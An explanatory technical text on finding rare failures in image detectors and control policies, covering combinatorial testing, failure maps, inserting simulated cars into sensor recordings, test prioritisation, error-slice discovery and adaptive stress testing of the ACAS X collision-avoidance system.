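Suppose a scene has six factors, such as weather and time of day, with four values each, which makes 4⁶ = 4,096 possible scenes. Combinatorial testing, which CIT4DNN applies to latent vectors, can reduce this number by requiring only that every pair of values from different factors appear together in at least one scene. Six factors form 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, so there are 240 combinations to cover. Each scene covers 15 of them, so the tester needs at least 16 scenes.

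A simple construction does it in 25. Let a and b each run from 0 to 4, and give the six factors the values

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The values of any two factors determine a and b, so every pair of values from 0 to 4 occurs exactly once. Each factor has only four values, numbered 0 to 3, so the tester replaces every 4 with any of the others. Mathematicians call such a list a covering array. The smallest possible size is generally unknown, as the US standards institute NIST explains, so testers usually settle for a short list that a program can find quickly.

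At the engineering company Bosch, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, applied the method to a child crossing the road in front of a car. They described the scene with ten factors, including the time of day, fog, rain, the road surface and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. After they excluded impossible combinations, such as a wet road without reflections, 9,216 scenes remained:

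| What the tests must cover | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 21 |
| Every group of three | 73 |
| Every group of four | 210 |
| Every possible scene | 9,216 |

Random selection was less efficient. A random set of 21 scenes missed about 28 of the 321 possible pairs, and even 50 scenes missed about three. The method can also extend an existing test set. Eight scenes the company already had covered 175 pairs, and 15 more covered the rest.

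Scenes that cover every pair of values can still miss many groups of three. In the example with six factors, there are 1,280 groups of three values and each scene contains 20, so 25 scenes leave at least 780 of them untested. A cyclist in the rain at dusk could easily be among these. One picture is also weak evidence about a combination. If the detector fails on 20% of scenes with rain and dusk, a test with only one such scene has an 80% chance of missing the problem.

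Gladisch and colleagues cite studies of ordinary software in which one factor or a pair of factors caused many of the errors. The same may not hold for detectors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes a detector whose errors depended on the combination of a vehicle's type, its colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers, even though nothing in the scene changed position.

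Combinatorial testing needs an extra step for continuous quantities such as distance and speed. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one approach, which divides these quantities into intervals, covers the combinations of intervals and then draws exact values from each, often according to how common they are in real traffic. Combinatorial testing also works without a simulator. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, 2023) uses it to combine phrases in the prompts for a text-to-image model.

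### DeepHyperion: a map of failures

A covering array spreads tests over the possible conditions but does not look for the hardest scene within each. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, present a method that does both. It works like this:

1. Choose two features of the input and divide each into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
2. Put some starting inputs into the cells they belong to. Each cell keeps only the input that comes closest to failure.
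3. Pick a filled cell at random, change its input slightly and run the system under test.
4. Find the cell for the changed input. If that cell is empty, or its current input is further from failure, store the new one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the time runs out.

Picking cells at random prevents the search from concentrating on the worst failure found so far. For a detector, the result might look like this invented map, which shows the lowest confidence found for a pedestrian:

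| | Up to 25% hidden | 25–50% hidden | 50–75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Dusk | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Night | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector can miss a pedestrian who is 25–50% hidden at dusk or at night, but testing found no such failure at noon. The map shows the worst case found in each cell, so a low number doesn't mean the detector usually fails there. DeepHyperion therefore also records the share of generated inputs that failed. Zohdinasab and colleagues call a cell highly failure-prone if this share exceeds 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 65%. With a 95% interval, a cell where every test fails needs at least eight tests to qualify.

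DeepHyperion was tested on a digit classifier and a simulated car that keeps to its lane, not on an object detector. For digits, the features were the slant, thickness and continuity of the strokes. DeepHyperion laid out each pair of features as a grid and found failures in more than 100 cells of every grid. With slant and thickness, it produced an average of 7,292 misclassified digits in an hour, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. The comparison favours DeepHyperion, because its search is designed to fill these grids. Cells at the edge of a grid may also contain digits that people can no longer read.

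People have to choose the features and find a way to measure them. Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped the smoothness of a digit as a feature because raters often disagreed about it and no formula matched their ratings. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) later presented DeepTheia, which extracts features automatically, and DeepAtash, which searches for failures in a cell that the tester chooses. DeepAtash would suit a developer who already suspects a rare combination of features. Experts who compared several ways of explaining failures, including feature maps, found none of the explanations useful in 28% of cases.

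### Inserting cars into camera and lidar recordings

A tester can also keep a real recording as the background and simulate only an added object. If the system combines a camera with lidar, the object must have the same position, size and angle in both. This is more demanding than scattering random lidar points, as the testers of Apollo did. *MultiTest* inserts cars in these steps:

1. It finds the road surface in the lidar data and chooses a free place and a plausible direction for the car.
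2. It traces virtual laser beams to a 3D model of the car and adds a lidar point wherever a beam first hits it. At twice the distance, the car receives about a quarter as many points.
3. It removes recorded points behind the car, which real beams could no longer reach.
4. It renders the same model with the real camera's settings, adjusts the colours and places it behind anything closer to the camera.
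5. It runs the system and checks that it finds the new car as well as the old objects. Objects that are more than 90% hidden don't count.
6. It keeps the car if the errors become more serious, and tries to add up to three cars in this way.

A missed object counts for more when it is close. If the lidar reaches 100 metres, a missed car at 10 metres scores 0.9 and one at 80 metres scores 0.2.

The researchers checked whether the image and lidar data matched by projecting the inserted car's lidar box onto the image and comparing it with the car's image box. The average IoU was 0.82. When they combined MetaOD, which changes only the image, with a tool that changes only the lidar data, the IoU was 0.01. A system that misses a car in such a recording has not necessarily made an error, because the image and lidar data conflict.

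The researchers tested three systems that combine both sensors, one that uses only lidar and one that uses only a camera. The table shows how far the average precision of 3D detection fell, averaged over the four systems that use lidar:

| Method | Fall in average precision |
|---|---|
| MetaOD and the lidar tool combined | 3.1 points |
| MultiTest, random insertion | 9.0 points |
| MultiTest, guided insertion | 22.8 points |

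Retraining on some of the guided tests raised average precision on the rest from 69.1 to 86.2, averaged over 2D and 3D detection. The remaining tests were also generated scenes, so this gain doesn't measure improvement on unaltered recordings.

MultiTest inserts only cars, and the researchers removed unusual vehicles such as racing cars from the collection of 3D models. MultiTest therefore tests unusual arrangements of ordinary cars, not unusual objects such as an overturned truck. Busy streets also leave less room for new cars, so the tests probably overrepresent emptier roads.

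### Do simulated failures recur in reality?

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether a classifier's results in simulation carry over to real photographs. Using 3D models of a real room and real objects, they chose ten simulated scenes for each object, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then arranged the real objects in the room in the same way and photographed them. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result in the simulation 85% of the time. If the simulation had no predictive value, the results would have matched about 50% of the time, because half the simulated scenes were failures.

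This is good evidence that failures found in simulation can also happen in reality, but it comes from a classifier tested on household objects in one room. Simulated and real results agreed less for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, perhaps because reflections are hard to simulate. Cars and wet roads also reflect light, so a street simulator may predict failures less accurately.

A simulated object can be much harder or easier to recognise than real ones. ResNet-18 recognised a bowl rendered in a simple pose on a white background 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for ImageNet photographs of bowls. For a baseball, the figures were 100% and 66%. Part of the difference may come from the particular objects, since each simulated result is based on a single 3D model.

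Simulators also have trouble reproducing weather. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) notes that the weather settings in game engines do not correspond to measurable quantities, such as 20 millimetres of rain an hour. It adds that simulators could not yet fully reproduce raindrops on the windscreen in front of a camera. A detector that passes a test in simulated rain may therefore fail in real rain.

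Fremont and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors trained only on images from Grand Theft Auto V performed well on real photographs, so game images contain much of the information a detector needs. However, the scenes that confuse a detector could still differ between the game and the road, even if it can learn to recognise cars from the game's imperfect images.

### Reconstructed scenes and world models

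Developers can try to narrow this gap by building the simulation from real recordings, for example by fitting a 3D model to the camera and lidar data from a drive. The tester can then view the street from a slightly different position or move a recorded car, and the car's bounding box moves with it. The textures and lighting come from a real street, but the recording lacks any surface the sensors didn't capture. If a truck drove past upright, the software would have to generate its underside to show it overturned.

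A driving world model is a generative network that learns from driving videos how a scene develops. Given some starting frames, a text description or a planned movement of the car, it generates the frames that follow. It can depict events for which nobody has built a 3D model, but unlike an ordinary simulator, it doesn't keep an exact record of every object. The tester can supply a layout of boxes for the model to follow, but then faces the label preservation problem again and has to check in every frame that the objects appear inside their boxes.

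A developer can show that a world model generates convincing video of a flood or an animal on the road, but a detector that fails on that video might not fail on real footage of the same event. To check whether failures carry over, a tester could have the model recreate labelled recordings and run the detector on both versions. If the detector missed 4% of pedestrians in the recordings and 9% in the recreated scenes, the generated images would account for more than half of the simulated misses. If nobody has recorded the event, the tester would have to stage it on a test track, much as Leclerc and colleagues staged scenes with mugs and hammers in a room.

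## Finding rare errors in images already collected

Street scenes recorded by test vehicles really occurred, so nobody has to check whether they are possible. But people have labelled only a small part of these recordings, and the errors are scattered through the rest. Suppose a developer has a million stored frames and can pay for labels on 1,000 of them. If the detector makes a serious error in 1 frame in 1,000, a random selection will contain about one error. The developer can find more by first ranking the frames by how likely the detector is to be wrong on them, which is called test prioritisation. Once people have labelled the errors, the developer needs to find out what they have in common to decide which images to collect. For example, if many of the errors involve cyclists seen from behind at dusk, the developer can collect more pictures of them.

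*Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, by Hu, Guo and colleagues, surveys 90 papers on testing with few or no labels. Those papers mainly concern networks that return a class or a single number, so applying their methods to detectors takes some extra work.

### DeepGini

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, rank images by how evenly the network spreads these probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability of class i, the score is

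ξ = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

Imagine drawing a class at random twice, using the network's probabilities each time. The two draws agree with probability Σ pᵢ², so ξ is the chance that they differ. It is 0 when the network puts everything on one class, and it reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely. Here are two invented predictions:

| Image | Truck | Bus | Car | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A truck behind some trees | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
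| An overturned truck | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The score depends only on the network's confidence, so the first image ranks near the top of the list although the network is right, and the second ranks near the bottom although the network is wrong. A classifier must divide its probability among the classes it was trained on, even for an object unlike anything in its training images, and it may assign nearly all the probability to one class.

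A common measure of a ranking is the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which is higher when errors appear earlier. For n images with k errors at positions o₁ to oₖ, it is

1 − (Σ oᵢ)/(kn) + 1/(2n).

If a list of ten images has errors in positions 1 and 3, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. The best possible order would score 0.90, and a random order scores 0.5 on average. Feng and colleagues rescaled the measure so that a perfect order scores 1. On 10,000 handwritten digits, DeepGini scored 0.984, while the best ranking based on a coverage criterion scored 0.658. Coverage also stops being useful early in the list. With a threshold of 0.75, 22 digits were enough to reach the neuron coverage of the whole set, so the other 9,978 could add none.

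### Errors the network is sure about

DeepGini's high score means that the network was unsure about most of its errors on ordinary digits, but this may not hold for rare inputs. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that rankings based on confidence can put confident errors late and waste labels on images that the network got right with low confidence.

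Their method uses copies of the network saved during training. For each image, it measures how far the probabilities from an earlier copy are from the final ones,

½ Σ |pᵢ(earlier) − pᵢ(final)|,

and averages this over up to 30 copies. If an earlier copy gave the overturned truck 0.60 for "truck", 0.35 for "bus" and 0.05 for "car", the difference from the final prediction is ½(0.58 + 0.62 + 0.04) = 0.62, which is large. The method adds a second term that is high when the final network's top two classes are close. Liu and colleagues report gains of 4.9% to 20.6% over competing methods on a measure of how early errors appear under a small labelling budget. The saved copies give no warning, however, if they were all equally sure that the truck was a bus.

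Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, compare each new image with the training images instead. Their method, DuFP, works as follows:

1. Record the activations of the network's second-to-last layer for every training image, and group them by class.
2. For a new image, measure how far one must go from its activations to reach a set number of training images from each class. A short distance means that the class is dense around the new image.
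3. Calculate an ambiguity score, which is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class.
4. Calculate an atypicality score, which is high when few training images of the predicted class are nearby.
5. Take the logarithm of both scores, rescale each to run from 0 to 1, and combine them as (1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · atypicality. The usual value of λ is 0.2.

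An overturned truck that the network confidently classifies as a bus might have an ambiguity of 0.1 and an atypicality of 0.9, for a total score of 0.26. An ordinary bus with 0.1 on both would score 0.10, so the truck moves up the list.

The researchers tested DuFP on four collections of images and two of text, each in an unaltered, a corrupted and a partly adversarial version. It had the best APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second best in the other four. Averaging the published results for the four image collections gives:

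| Images | DeepGini | DuFP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.1% | 86.1% |
| Corrupted by noise, blur, weather and similar effects | 74.6% | 76.3% |
| Half adversarial | 59.0% | 68.3% |

Scores are lower toward the bottom of the table partly because errors are more common there. If errors occur on a fraction e of the images, even a perfect ranking scores only 1 − e/2.

DuFP's advantage is large only for adversarial images, which cameras almost never record. It averages less than two points on corrupted images and is 0.6 points on ImageNet-100, the only one of these collections with detailed photographs. DuFP also needs the training images and the network's activations, while DeepGini needs only the network's outputs. But none of the collections was designed to include familiar objects in unfamiliar poses, such as overturned trucks, so the experiment did not test the case where atypicality should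 help most.

### Many errors or many kinds of error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 methods for selecting test inputs in 30 settings, many of which mixed familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs. They counted the networks' errors on these inputs and grouped similar errors into clusters, treating each cluster as one underlying fault. To check whether the errors in a cluster shared a fault, they retrained networks on part of the cluster. For digits, accuracy rose by 67 percentage points on the rest of that cluster and by 21 points on the other clusters.

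The table shows their results for one digit classifier. DSA, the distance-based version of surprise adequacy, selects the images that differ most from the training images.

| Digits to choose from | Errors: random | Errors: DeepGini | Errors: DSA | Clusters: DeepGini | Clusters: DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.0 | 51.3 | 59.8 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Half corrupted | 14.3 | 76.8 | 115.0 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
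| Half from another collection | 9.5 | 69.0 | 119.8 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| Half adversarial | 61.3 | 118.3 | 125.0 | 16.5 | 6.8 |

In the last row, every image that DSA chose was an error, but those errors formed fewer than half as many clusters as DeepGini's. Even random selection produced more clusters (11.3) from half as many errors. Labelling many examples of the same error does little to help a developer find rare weaknesses.

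DSA found an average of 105.1 errors across all 22 classification settings, compared with 59.1 for DeepGini and 15.6 for random selection. Only seven of those settings used images, all of handwritten digits, and the rest used film reviews and Android apps. Surprise adequacy did much worse in the DuFP experiments, probably because Li and colleagues first converted it into a coverage score, whereas the comparison of 15 methods used it to rank the images directly.

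Neuron coverage did better here than the earlier evidence suggests, but only for steering networks, where DeepGini cannot be used because the networks don't output class probabilities. Neuron coverage found the most errors in six of the eight steering settings, averaging 66.1 compared with 38.3 for random selection.

Accuracy estimates based on DSA's selections were off by 73.1 percentage points on average in the classification settings, compared with 2.0 for random selections. Retraining on DSA's selections also lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, so the method that finds the most errors doesn't necessarily select the best images for retraining.

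### Ranking images for a detector

A detector returns many confidences per image, and the tester has to turn them into one score. For a box with confidence p, one can treat "right" and "wrong" as two classes, which turns DeepGini's formula into

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 0.5. In the street image described earlier, the car (0.94) scores 0.11, the cyclist (0.71) 0.41, the poster (0.41) 0.48 and the half-hidden pedestrian (0.22) 0.34. The ranking then depends on how the tester combines these numbers:

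| Score for the whole image | Street image | Street with 20 clearly visible cars |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over boxes | 1.35 | 2.26 |
| Mean over boxes | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Highest box | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Ranking by the sum puts the crowded street first, although the detector detects every car in it with high confidence. The mean avoids this, but adding 20 clear cars to the street image would lower its mean from 0.34 to 0.15 and hide the doubtful pedestrian. The highest score would stay at 0.48, so it seems the safest choice for finding a single rare object.

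The half-hidden pedestrian contributes to these scores only because the tester kept boxes with confidence below the detection threshold of 0.5. An overturned truck for which the detector returns no box at all adds nothing to the score, so its image ranks as low as a picture of an empty road. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, which was written for detectors, has the same limitation.

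To find objects that the detector missed in a frame, the tester needs evidence beyond its output on that frame. In a video, a pedestrian whom the detector finds in frames 1, 2, 4 and 5 was probably also there in frame 3. Lidar can reveal a solid object where the detector reports nothing, and CODA used this method to search a million scenes. A second detector can also help if it finds the object that the first one missed. All three methods can fail on the same object, such as a dark, flat piece of debris that every detector misses in every frame and that lidar barely registers. It is therefore sensible to spend part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen frames, because their selection doesn't depend on any of these signals.

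### Defining a slice

Once people have labelled enough images, the developer can look for slices, which are groups of inputs that share a recognisable property. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define a weak slice by comparing accuracy inside and outside it:

accuracy(inside) < accuracy(outside) − ε,

where ε is a margin that the developer chooses. They used 10 percentage points for the networks they trained. If a detector finds 92% of cyclists in general but 78% of cyclists seen from behind at dusk, the second group is a weak slice at that margin.

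The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy, because any set of misclassified images has an accuracy of zero. A useful slice must also be coherent, meaning that a person can say what its images have in common.

### Domino

Domino searches for such groups in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A vision-language model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so pictures with similar content have similar embeddings, and a sentence can be placed in the same space.
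2. **Group.** A mixture model divides the images into clusters. It assumes that each cluster has a typical embedding, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then compares what is left with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest one.

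If zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its label and ŷᵢ the network's prediction, the second step looks for the clusters j that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ|j) · P(yᵢ|j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ|j)^γ.

Suppose the collection has 70 pictures of trucks in snow, and the network classifies 30 of them as buses. A method that clusters images only by their embeddings would probably put all 70 in one cluster. Domino can separate the 30 because it also uses the network's predictions, which differ for those pictures. A higher γ gives labels and predictions more weight, which makes the clusters more uniform in their errors but less uniform in what they show. In the third step, subtracting the average truck embedding from the cluster's average embedding should leave mostly the snow.

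Wiles and colleagues had to generate images to find such descriptions, whereas Domino works on pictures that the developer already has.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tasks in which they knew the weak slice in advance. In some, they made one kind of object rare in the training images. In others, they tied a class to an irrelevant feature or gave one group many wrong labels. The tasks used everyday photographs, portraits, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare slices in everyday photographs, the top phrase Domino suggested was the slice's name or a synonym in 34.7% of cases, and its top ten phrases included a correct one in 57.4%.

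Domino missed almost two-thirds of the slices. When the network relied on an irrelevant feature, sorting the images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model. Each rare slice made up between 1% and 10% of its class, which is not very rare. If a condition occurs once in 20,000 street frames, a million labelled frames would contain only about 50 examples for Domino to group.

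### What people conclude from a slice

A developer who looks at a slice still has to work out what is wrong with the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a ResNet-18 on COCO to identify which objects a photograph contains, without drawing boxes, so an error was a missed object. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs of one kind of object, with the misses marked. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly.

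The researchers checked each description by collecting photographs that matched it and measuring the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy on that object in general.

| How the photographs were chosen | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice-discovery method | 49% |
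| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. People who looked at Domino's slices were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

Descriptions that fitted most of a slice's photographs were no more reliable than descriptions overall. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two slice-discovery methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods tend to select images the model gets wrong. Suppose the model misses 30% of all trains and also 30% of trains in snow. If the collection has 100 pictures of trains in snow, the model misses the train in 30 of them, and a method could show a person 16 of those and 4 that the model got right. The person would see an 80% failure rate and wrongly conclude that snow makes the model more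 likely to miss trains.

Students also described the same photographs differently. The three who saw each slice all gave the same description for only 25% of the slices, such as one showing broccoli on pizza, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

These results may be too favourable for rare inputs. The researchers could not check 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. Those descriptions probably include many of the rarest conditions.

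### Manifold compactness

Domino encourages coherence only indirectly, through its clusters. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) measure it directly in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. They link each image to the images with the most similar embeddings, then divide the number of links inside a slice by the number of images in it to get the slice's compactness. In a slice of three images, if each links to the other two, there are six links and the compactness is 2. If only two of them link to each other, there are two links and the compactness is 2/3.

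Their method, MCSD, gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the model's loss on image i (how wrong it is), and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image i links to image j and 0 otherwise. The first term favours errors, and the second favours images that belong together. The tester also sets a maximum size for the slice.

Yu and colleagues compared it with Domino on the benchmark that Domino's developers had built. The table shows the share of each method's top ten images that belonged to the known weak slice:

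| Cause of the weakness | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Reliance on an irrelevant feature | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

MCSD is also easier to use with detectors, because it needs a loss rather than class probabilities. The researchers applied it to a detector for driving images. Missed objects are less of a problem here than in ranking unlabelled frames, because a missed pedestrian can raise the loss once someone has labelled the pedestrian. But an embedding of a whole street scene may hardly change when a small pedestrian is added. A tester could instead crop the area around each labelled object and give each crop its own embedding and loss.

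### Testing with words instead of pictures

Domino and MCSD can only group existing images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limitation for classifiers built on top of CLIP. Such a classifier normally takes an image's embedding as input, but a tester can instead give it the embedding of a sentence, such as "a photo of a gull in a forest", and check whether it still predicts "waterbird".

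This works because the embeddings of an image and its caption differ by roughly the same vector g for every pair. If x is the image's embedding, y the caption's and W the classifier's weights, then

Wx ≈ W(y + g) = Wy + Wg.

The vector g is almost perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another, so Wg tends to be close to zero for a trained classifier. The classifier should then give similar outputs for the sentence and the picture. The tester lists properties that might matter, combines them into many sentences and looks for combinations that the classifier gets wrong.

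The researchers tried this on three collections in which they already knew the weakness. In one, 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appeared in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. They report that the method identified the known weaknesses and that further training on sentences alone reduced errors on real images.

The method can test a condition that no stored image shows, but someone has to think of the condition first. It also skips the part of the system that processes images. The text "a pedestrian in thick fog" specifies a pedestrian, but a photograph of that scene might contain almost nothing CLIP can recognise. The method can therefore miss perception errors, which matter most for rare road scenes. Detectors such as YOLO26 don't use CLIP's embeddings, so the method can't test them.

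Because vision-language models accept questions directly, the search for their failures can be automated. In April 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a questioner that looks for failures in such models. It found 126, a modest lead of about 16% over the 109 found by the best baseline. The number of separate weaknesses that caused these failures matters more than the number of failures.

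### Small slices and chance

A slice for a rare condition usually contains few images, so its error rate is uncertain. Suppose a detector fails on 30% of all cyclist images and on 6 of 10 images of cyclists in the rain at dusk. The exact 95% confidence interval for the slice's error rate runs from 26% to 88%, so the detector may do no worse on the slice than on other cyclist images. With 60 errors in 100 images, the interval would be about 50% to 70%, and the slice's error rate would be clearly above 30%.

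Searching through more slices makes it more likely that some will look bad by chance. If the true error rate is 30%, a random group of 10 images has at least 6 errors 4.7% of the time. A developer who examines 100 such groups should expect about five that look this bad, even if the detector has no particular weakness. Slice-discovery methods increase this risk because they select groups based on their errors. MCSD, for example, returns a slice of the requested size whether or not a real weakness exists.

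The developer should therefore measure the error rate on images that played no part in finding the slice. If the labelled collection has too few, the developer can search the unlabelled recordings for more. Johnson and colleagues did a similar search to check the students' descriptions. They used CLIP to rank photographs by how well they matched each description, then confirmed the matches by hand. Ranking images this way favours those that show the condition clearly, so the measured error rate may be too low.

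The new images should also come from different drives, because frames from a single encounter are not independent. Ranking or grouping recordings cannot show how the detector would respond to a situation the vehicles never encountered, such as a cyclist in the rain at dusk.

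## How the testing of control policies differs

Most of the tests described so far show a network one image and judge one output. A control policy, such as the software that brakes a car or moves a robot's arm, is a function that chooses an action at each step based on observations. Its actions affect what it observes next. If a car starts braking a second earlier, it approaches a pedestrian at a different speed, and all its later observations differ.

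A test of a policy therefore consists of a starting condition and a sequence of disturbances, the parts of the environment's behaviour that the policy does not control. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the example of a car 35 metres from a crosswalk, travelling at 11.2 metres per second as a pedestrian starts to cross. At every time step, the tester chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the size of the errors in the car's sensors. This takes six numbers per step, so a test with 50 steps has 300 numbers. The policy fails if the car hits the pedestrian at any point.

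| | Detector tested on images | Control policy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One image | A starting condition and a sequence of disturbances |
| Test oracle | A human label, a second model, a consistency rule or a simulator's record | An event, such as a collision |
| Meaning of "rare" | Few or no examples in ordinary test sets, with the true frequency usually unknown | A low probability under a model of the disturbances |
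| Search signal | Confidence scores, gradients or activations | How close the run came to a failure, and how likely the disturbances were |
| Cost per test | A fraction of a second for the detector, and up to about 20 seconds to generate the image | Seconds to minutes in a simulator, and more on a physical robot |
| Why a reported failure may be invalid | The label is no longer right, or the scene could not occur | No policy could have avoided the failure, or the disturbances are unrealistic |

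One of the two most important differences is that a tester can detect a collision without labels, a second model or a metamorphic relation. The simulator records where the car and the pedestrian are, so a program can check whether they touch.

With a model of the disturbances, the tester can also calculate the probability of each failure. If the tester specifies how often pedestrians speed up, slow down or stop, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Failures found with an image generator usually come without a probability. As with the runway detector, the calculated probability is only as accurate as the disturbance model.

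The main difficulty is the number of possible sequences. With only ten choices at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences, and a good policy fails on very few of them.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the environment as a player that tries to make the system fail. The player is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because some sequence of disturbances can almost always cause a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no policy could prevent that crash.

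The player receives a reward in three cases:

- At every step before the end, it receives log p(x|s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in situation s. This is closer to zero for likely disturbances.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus R.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d measures how far the run was from a failure.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so a higher sum means a more likely sequence. Here are three invented runs with three disturbances each:

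| Probabilities of the disturbances | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total if R = 0 | Total if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | −3.9 | Collision | −3.9 | 96.1 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 | −7.6 | Collision | −7.6 | 92.4 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −1.5 | Miss by 1 metre | −2.5 | −2.5 |

With no bonus, the near miss has the highest total, so the search returns a run without a failure. With a bonus of 100, both collisions rank above the near miss, with the more likely one first. Koren and colleagues get the same effect by subtracting a large constant from every run that ends without a failure.

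Lee and colleagues could not see inside the system they tested, because they had it only as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden. They therefore let the search choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to an earlier point by replaying them. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which works like this:

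1. Start the simulator from a fixed situation.
2. At each step, either try a new seed or choose one tried before. Among the old seeds, prefer those that led to high rewards, with a bonus for those tried less often.
3. On reaching a point that the search has not visited before, finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards and update the estimated value of every seed used on the way.
5. Repeat, and return the run with the highest total.

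Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This limit holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that the search can get stuck on a poorer solution. The limit also applies to each sequence separately, so a million failure sequences with a probability of one in a billion each would add up to a failure rate of 0.1%.

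### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. The tests counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own steering commands, drawn from a statistical model built from radar recordings. The simulated pilots always followed the system's advice, starting five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after each later one.

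The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation given the same computing time found none. The 18% rate is a poor measure of safety in use, because each encounter began in a position likely to lead to a near collision and the search then ran 2,000 simulations from it. In two large sets of randomly simulated encounters, a later prototype had near collisions in 0.017% and 0.036% of encounters.

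The most useful finding came from encounters with three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some runs all three received conflicting messages. The system told them all to keep the same climb rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Many of the other failures required odd behaviour, such as a pilot suddenly diving towards another aircraft just before passing it. Lee and colleagues believe such failures are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic warning that the simulator did not include. The reported likelihoods, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one encounter, are probability densities, so they help to rank similar failures but do not show how often any of them would happen.

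### Failures of one system but not another

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. They ran one simulator for each system, using the same seeds, and gave the search a reward for a failure under ACAS X and for a safe outcome under TCAS. For example, if the aircraft miss each other by 200 feet under ACAS X and by 900 feet under TCAS, the distance part of the reward is 900 − 200 = 700.

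DeepXplore's objective for image classifiers has a similar form. It lowers one network's confidence in a class while keeping the others' confidence high. But when two classifiers disagree, the tester still has to find out which one is wrong, whereas in the aircraft tests the near collision shows which system failed. Both methods miss failures that the systems share, but the aircraft testers can find those by running the ordinary search on each system.

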